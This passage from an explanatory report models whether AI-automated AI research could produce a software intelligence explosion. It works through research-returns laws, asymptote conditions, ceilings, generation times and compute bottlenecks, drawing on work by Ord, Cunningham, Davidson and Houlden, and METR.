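Each doubling of effort then adds the same amount to the growth rate instead of multiplying it. MacAskill and Moorhouse use this form as a robustness check in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They mainly argue that AI could bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade, because total AI cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as human cognitive labour, while world research effort grows by less than 5% a year.

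Increasing a workforce of one million tenfold raises growth by 17% in the logarithmic form and multiplies it by 3.2 in a power law with λ = 0.5. The logarithmic result depends on the unit. Counting the same workforce in hours, at 2,000 hours per person a year, reduces the increase to 11%. The power law gives the same result in either unit, because changing the unit changes only θ.

The logarithmic form suits a slowly growing research sector better than it suits AI. If a million researchers increase by 5% a year, they number about 11 million after fifty years, and growth speeds up by only 18%. In the shared record, effort rises by 14 e-folds in twelve years. Under the logarithmic form, this would have doubled the growth rate of A even from a starting value of one million, but the growth rate in the record is constant. A term for ideas getting harder to find, A^(−β), would roughly offset the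 increase if β were about 0.05.

In the software-only loop, this form has no vertical asymptote. With β = 0, growth still accelerates, but slowly. For a million researchers and initial growth of 1.1 e-folds a year, the growth rate doubles about every nine years. With any positive β, the loop eventually fizzles, because A^(−β) falls faster than the logarithm rises. Under constant exponents, the loop can still explode with a positive β, as long as λ is larger than β. Whether the loop explodes therefore depends on whether effort enters as a power law, as well as on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

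### The case for the simple form

Growth economists have used the Jones law for three decades, and it includes older models as special cases. Setting λ = 1 and β = 0 gives Paul Romer's 1990 model, in which a constant workforce produces constant growth. If both exponents are zero, technology grows at a fixed rate regardless of how much research is done. Economists have also applied the law to computer hardware, agriculture and medicine.

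Erdil and colleagues consider the power law appropriate wherever exponentially growing effort should eventually bring exponential growth in A. The same principle helps in choosing how to measure A. For Stockfish, they treat a gain of about 143 points of Elo, the usual rating of playing strength, as multiplying A by e.

Another reason to start with a power law is that, over a short enough range, it approximates almost any smooth relation between growth, effort and the level of A. Such a relation is close to a straight line on logarithmic scales, where a power law is exactly straight, and the exponents λ and β are the local slopes. Forecasting the effect of doubling effort next year takes little more than these slopes, even if the true equation is more complicated.

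We don't know how far the approximation holds. US productivity rose only about 2.5-fold between 1948 and 2014, and linear programming improved ninefold in twenty years. Computer vision improved about 10,000-fold in ten years, but its record is a single average rate, so it can't show whether β changed during that time. The Stockfish series is detailed enough to test this, but Erdil and colleagues compared the law only with a version in which effort has no influence, not with one in which the exponents change as A rises.

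## What if the returns to research change as the software improves?

The β in the Jones law doesn't have to be constant. It can depend on the level of A, so that the difficulty of finding further improvements rises faster or more slowly as the software improves. Cunningham and colleagues use the same variables as Jones but let the elasticities vary, because they expect bottlenecks to change them.

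A small, steady rise in β can turn an asymptote into a temporary surge in growth. In the software-only loop with λ = 1 and initial growth of 1.1 e-folds a year, a constant β of 0.5 puts the asymptote 1.8 years away. If β instead starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.05 with each e-fold of A, the two cases are hard to tell apart after one year, since A has risen 4.9-fold with the constant β and 4.7-fold with the rising one. But once A has grown 22,000-fold, the rising β reaches 1 and r has fallen from 2 to 1. Growth peaks at that point, 2.3 years after the start, at 13 e-folds a year, and then slows. It is back to 1.1 e-folds a year 4.7 years after the start, by which time A has risen by 20 e-folds, or nearly 500-million-fold. At the original pace, this would have taken 18 years.

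### A general law of growth

Ord studies all such cases together by writing the feedback loop as

rate of change of A = f(A)

where f can be any function of the level of A. In the software-only loop with constant exponents, f(A) = kA^(1+λ−β), with k a constant. This is a natural choice, but only one of many. If β varies with A, f is no longer a power function.

To find out whether A reaches infinity by some date, Ord adds up the time that each small gain takes. At level A, software improves at the rate f(A), so a small gain dA takes dA/f(A) years. The time needed to pass every finite level is therefore

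t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from the starting level A(0) to infinity

If this integral converges, the curve has a vertical asymptote at t*. If the integral diverges, A stays finite at every date, however fast it grows. The condition also requires f to be positive at every level above the start, since growth stops wherever f falls to zero. For the power law, the integral converges when λ is greater than β and equals 1/((λ − β)g), the date given by the exact solution.

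Infinitely many gains can occur in a finite time if each takes sufficiently less time than the one before, as the doublings do in the explosive example by Chan and colleagues. With constant exponents, this condition holds whenever the growth rate rises with A. With other functions, it may not hold even if the growth rate rises with A.

### Three functions close to the border

Ord compares functions that differ only slightly from f(A) = A, which gives steady exponential growth. They are easier to understand if we measure progress by the natural logarithm of A, so that each unit is one e-fold. The time needed for the next e-fold is roughly one divided by the current growth rate.

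With f(A) = A^1.001, the growth rate is A^0.001. This rate rises by 0.1% with each e-fold, so each e-fold takes 0.1% less time than the last. These times form a geometric series with a finite total, but that total is about a thousand times as long as the first e-fold.

If f(A) = A log A, the growth rate is log A, so the tenth e-fold increase in A takes about a tenth as long as the first, and the hundredth about a hundredth as long. The total time is roughly proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, so A does not reach infinity in finite time.

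With f(A) = A (log A)^2, the times shrink as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and their sum is finite.

In the table, all three start at log A = 1 with growth of about one e-fold a year.

| f(A) | Growth rate when log A = 10 | Time to log A = 10 | Time to log A = 100 | Time to log A = 1,000 | Asymptote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A^1.001 | 1.01 | 9.0 years | 94 years | 631 years | 999 years |
| A log A | 10 | 2.3 years | 4.6 years | 6.9 years | none |
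| A (log A)^2 | 100 | 0.90 years | 0.99 years | 0.999 years | 1 year |

If dA/dt = A log A, the growth rate of A is log A, which grows exponentially, doubling every 0.7 years. A therefore grows faster than exponentially but stays finite at every date. Ord's solution is A(t) = A(0)^(e^t), a double exponential.

The A^1.001 curve reaches an asymptote after 999 years, but the A log A curve is far ahead of it for almost all of that time. So whether a curve has an asymptote is a poor guide to how fast software would improve over the next decade.

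The same functions can be written as the Jones law with a β that changes with A. With λ = 1, A log A corresponds to β = 1 − 1/log A, so r is 1.11 when log A is 10 and 1.01 when it is 100. For A (log A)^2, r is 1.25 and 1.02 at the same levels. In both cases r is always above 1 and falls towards 1 as A grows, but only A (log A)^2 has an asymptote. When the exponents vary, r > 1 still means that growth is accelerating at that level of A, but even r > 1 at every level doesn't guarantee an asymptote.

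Accelerating growth in a short record does not show that growth is heading for a vertical asymptote. Ord gives the example of a measure, A, that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If this pattern continued, A would grow as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. This is faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity in finite time.

Ord suggests that an intermediate case such as A log A could arise if A measures the number of automated researchers and each one's contribution is proportional to the logarithm of their total number, because they benefit slightly from each other's work. The futurist Ray Kurzweil proposed the same form in 2003, partly because he found infinite knowledge in a finite world hard to believe. But the range of such functions is narrow, and Ord notes that any duplication of work or growing difficulty of finding ideas could easily push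 the loop out of that range. He considers intermediate growth much more likely once the time needed for each round of the loop is included.

### Why returns might fall

Tadepalli notes that AI research has already used up some easy gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of data. A constant β already allows for such gains running out. r falls only if ideas get harder to find at an increasing rate, or if the research effort that comes from better software grows more slowly.

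One reason this may happen is that AI systems can find only some kinds of improvement. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach all the apples, but AI agents can reach only a share h of them, near the bottom. If x is the money spent on people and y the money spent on agents,

share of apples left = h e^(−px − qy) + (1 − h) e^(−px)

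where p and q are the rates at which a unit of spending on people and on agents finds the apples within reach. The first term counts the low apples, which both can pick, and the second counts the high ones.

Suppose agents can reach 30% of the apples and find them ten times as fast per dollar as people do, with p = 1 and q = 10 when money is in millions of dollars. Agents pick more apples than people at small budgets, but at about $343,000 each has picked 29%. If both budgets double, people reach 50% and agents only 30%, because the agents have few reachable apples left. Running an agent twice is therefore not like hiring two people. The cheapest plan is to spend the first $135,000 on agents and everything after that on people.

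Cunningham and Shetty connect this model to the Jones law by defining A so that cumulative human effort has a constant elasticity. The elasticity of agent effort then falls as spending rises. If the human elasticity is 1, the agent elasticity in this example is 0.96 after $10,000 of spending, 0.65 after $100,000 and 0.14 after $343,000.

The model also gives a reason to doubt that a single number, A, can describe software. If people picked 29% of the apples, they took them evenly from the whole tree, and agents can still make quick progress. If agents picked that 29%, hardly any low apples are left. A is the same in both cases, but the returns to further agent effort are very different, so no function β(A) could describe both.

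In this model, progress jumps when a new generation of more capable agents arrives. Human researchers then drive progress again, at their old rate of return. Cunningham and Shetty expect total progress to look smoother than this, because companies release AI models often and human discoveries create new work for agents. Their model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and the help AI gives to human researchers.

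Changing returns don't rule out an explosion. In a second version of the apple-picking model, how high agents can reach depends on how many apples people and agents have already picked. Agents can sustain progress alone if there are enough apples just above their current reach. Returns may therefore rise in one part of the tree and fall in another, and nobody knows how the remaining software improvements are distributed.

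METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed error in the shortest time. It defined an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve equal improvement. Six long runs starting from a March 2026 record gave horizons between zero and $3,000. The apparent gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but their returns diminished quickly.

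The result fits the apple-picking model, but it is not fully independent evidence because Cunningham and Shetty also worked on the test. The test covers one problem, at a scale far below frontier training. The agents also ran experiments wastefully, and experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR expects a better setup to reduce the cost but thinks it is unlikely to raise the maximum improvement.

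Returns to human effort on the same problem did not seem to fall. According to two interviews with leading contributors, a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,400. METR found that this effort had been fairly stable since January 2025, even though training kept getting faster. Taken literally, this means β is close to zero for people working on this problem. METR finds the stability surprising. The evidence for it is weak, consisting of the interviews and a language model's estimates of the work behind each contribution.

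### Growth spurts

Returns may also fall because AI speeds up only part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues think AI will very likely help more with some parts of model training than with others, causing growth spurts that end when the remaining parts become the bottleneck.

Suppose training has two necessary steps whose compute costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two steps, and AI improves only A₂. If both steps use the same amount of resources at first, doubling A₂ raises overall efficiency, A, by a third. A tenfold rise in A₂ raises A by 82%, and even an infinite rise only doubles it. The elasticity of A with respect to A₂ equals the second step's share of total resource use, so it falls from 0.5 to 0.09 after a tenfold improvement and 0.01 after a hundredfold one. AI research on A₂ could therefore keep accelerating while overall efficiency barely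 rose.

A step can also reach a point where no further improvement is possible. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, so it can become at most twice as efficient. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making finished models cheaper to run, and least in designing new architectures. A spurt would last longer if AI also began to improve the slow steps.

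Tadepalli's model has a similar mechanism, involving the share of research tasks that AI can do and its efficiency at them. Whichever improves faster stops being a constraint, and the returns to research move towards those of the slower one. His central estimates of these returns are 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. With these values, the loop could begin with returns well above the threshold of 1 and end close to it. The 95% interval for efficiency is 0.45 to 2.52, so returns could also end well below the threshold.

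### Why returns might rise

The software-only loop assumes full automation. Before that point, each improvement in software adds less to research effort because people still do much of the work. As AI takes over more tasks, each improvement should add more, and returns can rise even if ideas keep getting harder to find.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong this effect would have to be for AI progress to accelerate without growth in other inputs. The product of three elasticities has to exceed 1: the long-run returns to research (r), the gain in research effort from more capable AI, and the gain in capability from higher algorithmic efficiency.

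Cunningham and colleagues set r to 1, assuming that algorithmic efficiency, research staff and research compute have all tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Across models, the index rises by about 6.5 points for each e-fold of training compute. They assume that higher algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as more compute, so an e-fold of A also adds 6.5 points. Acceleration then requires each point to raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

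To compare this with recent experience, they use two Claude models 16 points apart, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. They assume that AI gave researchers no speed-up at the start of this period and a fourfold speed-up at the end, the figure Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. On these assumptions, the speed-up grew by roughly 9% a point. To meet the threshold, research effort would have had to rise almost twelvefold over the 16 points.

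The 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the reported fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. They also point out that speeding up people's tasks raises total research output by less, because research depends on more than labour. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold, which would work out to only 2–4% a point.

The threshold is uncertain too, because it depends on r. If r is 0.64, the value implied by the lower estimate that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 2023 budgets, the threshold is 24%. If r is 2, as the tenfold estimate of yearly progress implies, the threshold falls to about 8%, and the reported speed-up would already meet it. The assumption that efficiency and compute are interchangeable is also doubtful, given evidence that many algorithmic gains appear only at large scale.

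Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each point to increase. They observe that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute spent on running internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. But this growth also raises R, so r may now be below 1. They left this growth out of their calibration because AI labour probably still accounts for a small share of research spending.

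An average over 16 points can hide a large rise. If the effect rose in a straight line from zero, it would be twice the average at the last point, or about 17%, which is above the threshold. With a twofold speed-up instead of a fourfold one, it would be about 9%. The available data can't distinguish these cases.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest a second way to estimate the effect, which shows how far it might rise. They measure AI labour as the compute used to run the models, multiplied by capability to the power γ. The effect of one ECI point on research effort is then γ times the share of research spending that goes to AI labour. Older estimates put γ between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, the effect would reach the 15% threshold once AI labour accounted for about half of research spending. At 0.15, it would fall just short even if AI labour accounted for all research spending. Companies have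 not published this share, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that the estimates of γ combine studies of different tasks and different generations of models.

### The scale of measurement

Whether returns appear to rise or fall depends partly on how we measure the software. In chess, for example, Elo ratings measure playing strength on a logarithmic scale, so a gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning against a fixed opponent by ten. If a chess program gains 50 points a year, its Elo rating rises linearly but its odds improve exponentially, by about 33% a year. Ord points out that researchers sometimes describe chess progress as merely linear, although they could just as accurately call it exponential.

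The choice of scale also changes the exponents, even though the program's play is the same. Suppose the program improves at this pace with constant research effort. Measured by odds, its growth rate stays the same as its level rises, so β is 0. Measured in Elo, a gain of 50 points a year is 2.5% growth at 2,000 points but 1.7% at 3,000, so β is 1.

Some changes of scale matter less. If we replace A with its square, every growth rate doubles and β halves, so r doubles. But research effort now rises with the square root of the new measure, so a 1% increase in that measure raises effort by only 0.5%. The two changes cancel, and the threshold for acceleration stays the same. Tadepalli similarly notes that the level of technology has no natural unit, so the data can identify ratios of elasticities but not their individual sizes. The figures of 15% and 6.5 points also depend on the units of the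 ECI. If each ECI point were half as large, the slope would be 13 and the threshold 7.7%, but the product of the elasticities would not change.

Taking the logarithm of A has a larger effect because it can turn acceleration into steady or slowing growth. Under f(A) = A log A, the growth rate of A rises without limit, but log A grows at a constant rate. If A grows as e^(0.05t²), its growth rate still rises over time, but log A grows as t², so the growth rate of log A falls.

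An asymptote in A occurs on the same date in log A, since log A can reach infinity only when A does. Ord calls two measures "similar" if whenever one grows without bound, the other does too. Any two similar measures give the same answer about whether and when an asymptote occurs, even if growth is exponential in only one of them.

Some measures of AI progress can go to infinity without the system becoming infinitely intelligent. A system that makes an error in 10% of its tasks completes ten tasks per error on average, and one with a 1% error rate completes a hundred. As the error rate approaches zero, the number of tasks per error goes to infinity, but the success rate only rises to 100%. Reaching that asymptote would be impressive, but it would only mean that the system no longer makes mistakes on those tasks. Ord argues that METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks that AI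 systems can complete, behaves somewhat like this.

Algorithmic efficiency might have a similar problem. Ord doubts that unlimited effective compute would make current systems good at every intellectual task, particularly tasks with no clear way to check the quality of an answer. Algorithmic efficiency could therefore accelerate sharply while broader abilities improved much less.

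## What if progress has a ceiling or a speed limit?

In a fizzle, software keeps improving forever, only more and more slowly. If a best possible algorithm exists, however, progress has to stop there, no matter how much research people or AI systems do. The simplest way to add such a ceiling is to multiply the Jones law by the factor that gives the logistic curve its S shape:

growth rate of A = θ R^λ A^(−β) × (1 − A/Amax)

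Amax is the highest level that A can reach, and the factor in brackets falls to 0 as A approaches it.

The ceiling can also act on the logarithm of A:

growth rate of A = θ R^λ A^(−β) × (1 − ln A / ln Amax)

Here the factor is proportional to the number of e-folds left before the ceiling. We can set A to 1 in 2012, because a different starting value would change only θ. The table shows both factors for a ceiling at 100 times the 2024 level, with A following the shared record up to 2024.

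| Level of A | Factor with a plain ceiling | Factor with a ceiling on log A |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2018 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 2024 | 0.99 | 0.26 |
| 10 times 2024 | 0.90 | 0.13 |
| 50 times 2024 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| 90 times 2024 | 0.10 | 0.006 |

The plain ceiling still has no visible effect in 2024, but the ceiling on log A would already have cut growth by three quarters. Because growth in the shared record is constant, rising research effort would have had to make up for the loss. With λ = 0.5, making up for it by 2024 would require a β of about 0.43, compared with 0.53 without a ceiling. Part of what looks like ideas getting harder to find could therefore be the effect of an approaching ceiling.

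Both forms are special cases of a model in which β rises with A. The plain ceiling adds x/(1 − x) to β, where x is the fraction of the maximum already reached. The ceiling on log A adds 1/n, where n is the number of e-folds left before A reaches its maximum. In 2024, the plain ceiling adds 0.01 and the ceiling on log A adds 0.22.

In the software-only loop, growth speeds up until the addition equals λ − β. In the next table, both loops start at 1.1 e-folds a year, with λ = 1, β = 0.5 and a ceiling 100 times the starting level.

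| | Peak growth (e-folds a year) | Time to peak | Time for A to rise 90-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop without a ceiling | unlimited | 1.8 years | 1.6 years |
| Loop with a plain ceiling | 4.3 | 1.6 years | 1.9 years |
| Loop with a ceiling on log A | 1.8 | 1.8 years | 3.6 years |
| Steady growth, no loop | 1.1 | none | 4.1 years |

With a plain ceiling, most of the explosion still happens, and A reaches 90% of the ceiling only a few months later than it would reach that level without one. With a ceiling on log A at the same height, the loop saves about half a year compared with steady growth. A forecaster therefore needs to know both how high the ceiling is and how progress slows on the way to it.

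### How far away are the limits of software?

The most detailed attempt to put numbers on a ceiling is by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. They simulate what happens after AI systems take over all research at an AI company while compute stays fixed. They assume that r falls by the same amount each time software doubles and reaches zero at what they call the effective limits of software. Because they hold compute fixed, their r counts only the returns to labour, and they measure software by how many additional AI researchers an improvement is worth. Each doubling time follows from the last:

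next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

Here p is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when parallel labour doubles, and their central value for it is 0.3. With r at 1.2, their central starting value, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the one before. Halfway to the limit on a logarithmic scale, r is 0.6 and each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before. When r has fallen to 0.1, each doubling takes more than six times as long as the one before.

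Progress speeds up only until r falls to 1, which happens after a fraction 1 − 1/r₀ of the distance to the limit, where r₀ is the starting value of r. If the limit is 11 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) away and r starts at 1.2, progress accelerates for about 1.8 orders of magnitude, and its pace peaks only slightly more than 10% above where it began. If r starts at 2.4, progress accelerates for 6.4 orders of magnitude, and its pace rises more than fivefold.

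Davidson and Houlden put the limit 6 to 16 orders of magnitude beyond the first AI that can fully automate AI research. First, they assume that training this AI takes 10^28 operations and that a human brain performs about 10^24 over a lifetime of learning. If the AI matches a human expert, its training was four orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning, which they widen to a range of two to six. Second, they list reasons why human learning itself falls short of what is possible.

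| Source of further gains | Estimated factor |
|---|---|
| The brain sees too little data for its size | 10 to 100,000 |
| Only part of what people learn is relevant to the job | 3 to 10 |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 |
| Better learning algorithms than evolution found | 3 to 30 |
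| Closer coordination than language allows | 3 to 10 |

Multiplying the low ends together gives about four orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ends gives about fourteen. Davidson and Houlden suspect that some gains are counted under more than one heading, so they lower the upper estimate to ten.

The largest item, a gain of 4.5 orders of magnitude, is also one of the most speculative. It comes from applying a rule for language models, that training should use about 20 tokens per parameter, to a brain with 10^14 connections that takes in perhaps 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that brains may follow a completely different rule. Most of the other factors are guesses.

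Past progress offers little support for gains this large. The biggest measured improvement cited is a hundredfold drop over three years in the compute needed to match GPT-2. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude.

We also can't simply use Davidson and Houlden's estimate as a value for Amax. They estimate how far capability could rise with training compute held fixed, while algorithmic efficiency as defined here measures how far compute could fall with capability held fixed. These two limits may not be equally far away.

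Their estimate of the starting r also depends on the ceiling. They begin with Epoch AI's figure of 1.4 for computer vision and raise it to about 4, because better software makes AI researchers more capable as well as more numerous and because post-training brings further gains. They then lower it to 1.7, because neither experiment budgets nor the scale of the hardware will grow. Finally, they assume the limit is ten orders of magnitude away, so r falls by 0.17 with each order of magnitude of progress. Three more by 2030 bring it to 1.2.

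If the limit were only six orders of magnitude away, the same arithmetic would give a starting r of 0.85, and progress would slow from the start. The simulations leave out this connection because they draw the starting r and the distance to the limit from separate ranges.

### What the simulations show

Davidson and Houlden ran many simulations with values drawn from wide ranges: 0.4 to 3.6 for the starting r, 0.15 to 0.6 for p, and 2 to 32 for the immediate speed-up from automation, with a median of 8. They express the results in years of overall AI progress at the recent pace. Assuming that software has supplied half of that progress, achieving three years of overall progress through software alone takes six years' worth of software improvement.

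| Progress from software alone | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

The three-year result depends mainly on the immediate speed-up. A year of software progress at eight times the usual speed would produce four years of overall progress, even without an explosion. Davidson and Houlden think ten years of progress in one year would require a limit more than ten orders of magnitude away and returns that stay favourable until software nears that limit. Thirty years in one would take about 30 orders of magnitude of software improvement, or a new paradigm that improves AI by other means.

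In a variant where AI speeds up research gradually over five years, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rises from about 18% to 32%. The researchers think this is because that variant uses a higher starting r and a more distant limit. The chance of three years' progress in one year hardly changes.

Davidson and Houlden call their calculation back-of-the-envelope and say the distance to the limit is especially uncertain. They also say their assumption that r falls steadily could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns could collapse far from the limit if most of the remaining improvements need huge experiments, or they could hold up until software is within a factor of ten of the limit.

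### Ceilings below the best possible software

An explosion may also stop well before software is as good as it could be. Ord lists several places where it might do so:

- Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn new facts, and it could not predict chaotic systems.
- Energy and materials are finite, and expanding beyond the solar system would be slow.
- The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
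- The best possible neural network may fall far short of the best possible algorithm.
- Training data may contain too little about some subjects, especially knowledge that people can't easily put into words.
- The first AI in the chain may have limitations that its successors inherit.

Growing complexity could have the same effect if a system became harder to improve as it got larger. Two explosions could therefore end at very different levels, and neither would necessarily produce the all-knowing machine assumed in some discussions.

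The explosive equations can still be useful if progress has a ceiling. Ord compares them with exponential growth, which describes the early part of many S-curves very well. If the ceiling is many orders of magnitude above the start, a hyperbola (the curve that constant exponents give when r is above 1) could be accurate for only a short time and still cover most of the rise in capability.

### The time needed for each round

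Progress can be limited in speed as well as in level. In the equations so far, every improvement feeds back into research immediately. In reality, an AI system has to find an improvement, and its developer often has to train a new model, before the next round of research can benefit. Ord calls the time each round takes the "generation time".

If no round can be shorter than some minimum, A cannot reach infinity by any date, because only a finite number of rounds fit into the time before it and each adds a finite amount. Ord proves more generally that A has a vertical asymptote if and only if the durations of all future rounds add up to a finite time and their gains add up to infinity.

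The gain from each round has little effect on whether A reaches infinity in finite time. If the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A, A grows extremely fast but is still finite at every date, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite sum. If the nth round instead takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A, A does reach infinity in finite time, because the round times have a finite sum and the gains do not.

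Suppose that each round doubles A, that the first round takes six months and that every later round takes 20% less time than the one before. Without a minimum round time, infinitely many rounds fit into 30 months, so A goes to infinity. Now suppose that no round can take less than a month. The loop reaches this minimum after nine rounds and 26 months, and A then doubles every month. At 30 months, A has risen about 8,000-fold, and it keeps growing exponentially, six times as fast as at the start.

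After that point, the curve depends on what each round adds. Adding a constant amount gives a straight line, and adding a constant proportion gives an exponential, which Ord finds quite plausible. If the proportion keeps rising, growth remains faster than exponential but still has no asymptote.

Ord thinks the generation time very likely has a minimum. The loops in AI development take anywhere from seconds, for an agent rewriting the software around it, to months for a better pre-training method and decades for a new way of making chips. The fast loops improve only a small part of the system, so their gains probably run out quickly unless the slow loops also advance. He expects growth to accelerate while the generation time shrinks, become a fast exponential once it reaches its minimum, and level off as A nears a ceiling.

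Davidson and Houlden examine one part of this problem, the need to train new models from scratch. They assume that whenever the pace of software progress doubles, training time must halve, and that developers use some of their efficiency gains to shorten it. A pace that would have doubled after five doublings of software therefore doubles after six. The results barely change. The chance of three years of progress in one year is 57% with retraining and 56% without it.

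This test accounts for the drawbacks of shorter training but doesn't set a minimum training time, which is the limit Ord has in mind. A minimum could matter a great deal because, in the central case, software doubles about every 11 days just after automation. If every gain had to wait for a three-month training run, each new model would need software 256 times as good as the last to keep up that pace. Post-training improvements don't have to wait that long, so the true requirement is probably less extreme.

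We can learn little about generation times from historical data, which usually give doubling times. A doubling time combines the length of a round with the size of its gain, so monthly rounds that each double A have the same doubling time as yearly rounds that each raise it 4,096-fold. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

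### Limits on parallel research

A shortage of time can also limit research within a single round. Under the Jones law, enough researchers can make any amount of progress in five minutes. Trammell's alternative combines A and R in a CES function with a negative ρ, so that each becomes a bottleneck when the other is plentiful. A simple equation of this kind is

rate of change of A = θ (A^ρ + R^ρ)^(ν/ρ)

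where ν gives the returns to scale, so that doubling both A and R multiplies the rate by 2^ν. With ρ = −1 and ν = 1, this becomes

growth rate of A = θ R / (A + R)

When R is much smaller than A, doubling the effort nearly doubles the growth rate, as it does in the Jones law with λ = 1. When R is much larger than A, the growth rate approaches θ, and adding researchers barely raises it until A has risen.

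The effect of a sudden jump in effort therefore depends on how close research already is to the limit. If R equals A in the equation's units, a hundredfold rise in effort only doubles the growth rate. If R is a hundredth of A, the same rise increases the growth rate 50-fold. We can't determine which case we are in from the shared record, because A and R grow at nearly the same rate in it. Their ratio barely changes, so either starting point gives almost steady growth.

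In the software-only loop, R is proportional to A, and with ν = 1 growth is a steady exponential. With ν above 1, the loop still explodes, but there is a limit to how much sooner extra researchers can make the asymptote arrive. For example, if ν = 1.5, ρ = −1, R equals A and growth is 1.1 e-folds a year, even unlimited researchers could raise growth to only 3.1 e-folds a year at the current level of A, and the asymptote would be at least 7.7 months away. Under the Jones law, a large enough jump in effort could bring the asymptote arbitrarily close.

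Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that a limit on how much research can happen at once (bounded parallelizability) adds a parameter to the usual models, which use past growth rates alone to predict whether the loop explodes. The extra parameter makes the models more realistic but harder to estimate, because research effort has never jumped far enough ahead of A to reveal the limit.

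### When better algorithms need more training compute

A ceiling can also apply to what AI systems can do while their algorithms continue to improve. Researchers usually assume that capability, C, is algorithmic efficiency times training compute, T. Much of the measured gain in efficiency appears only in large training runs, however, so Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T

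When A is smaller than T, this is the usual formula. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing, and capability stays at T² until training compute grows.

| A | T | C under the usual formula | C with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

Under this formula, automated researchers with a fixed T could discover better algorithms that need a larger T to be used. Capability would stop rising, and so would the quality of the researchers, which would break the feedback loop even if r were well above 1. A would then follow the Jones law with constant effort, so its growth rate would decline.

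Growth stops abruptly at the limit. If A starts at a hundredth of T and the loop has λ = 1, β = 0.5 and initial growth of 1.1 e-folds a year, capability rises a hundredfold along the explosive curve in 1.6 years, then stops. A tenfold increase in training compute would then raise capability by up to another hundredfold, because it would also let developers use algorithms that were previously out of reach.

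Past data provide only a weak test of this limit. Researchers estimate efficiency by dividing capability by compute, which under this formula gives the smaller of A and T. If compute had been the limit all along, measured efficiency would have grown as fast as training compute, at 1.4 to 1.6 e-folds a year. The central estimate is about 1.1, but the confidence interval of Ho and colleagues is 0.6 to 1.8, which includes that range. If A was still below T in 2024, past data would show no sign of the limit.

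Cunningham and colleagues leave open the possibility of rapid self-improvement with fixed compute. If growing budgets cause the bias towards large training runs, a lasting limit on compute might lead people or AI systems to look for algorithms that get more out of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

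## What if research labour cannot replace computing power?

Automated researchers need compute both to test their ideas and to train better models. A company with a fixed stock of chips can run only so many experiments at once, however many researchers it has. If more thinking cannot make up for a shortage of experiments, more research labour will speed up progress much less than the Jones law predicts.

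The Jones law takes research effort, R, as a single number. To study this bottleneck, we have to build R from labour (L), which includes automated researchers, and the compute they use for experiments (K). Economists usually do this with a CES formula:

R = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight a lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when compute matters more. The exponent ρ equals (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that produces a given amount of research at the lowest cost will use σ percent more compute per employee.

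Suppose a laboratory starts with one unit of each input and equal weights, so R is 1. It then adds researchers but no chips.

| σ | ρ | R with 10 times the labour | R with 100 times the labour | R with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 30 | unlimited |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 10 | unlimited |
| 0.7 | −0.43 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0 | minus infinity | 1 | 1 | 1 |

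At σ = 1 the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas form, R = K^a L^(1−a), and each tenfold rise in labour multiplies R by the same factor. At σ = 0 every researcher needs a fixed amount of compute, so adding researchers without adding compute does not raise R. Economists call the inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

### A ceiling on speed

When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and only the compute term remains:

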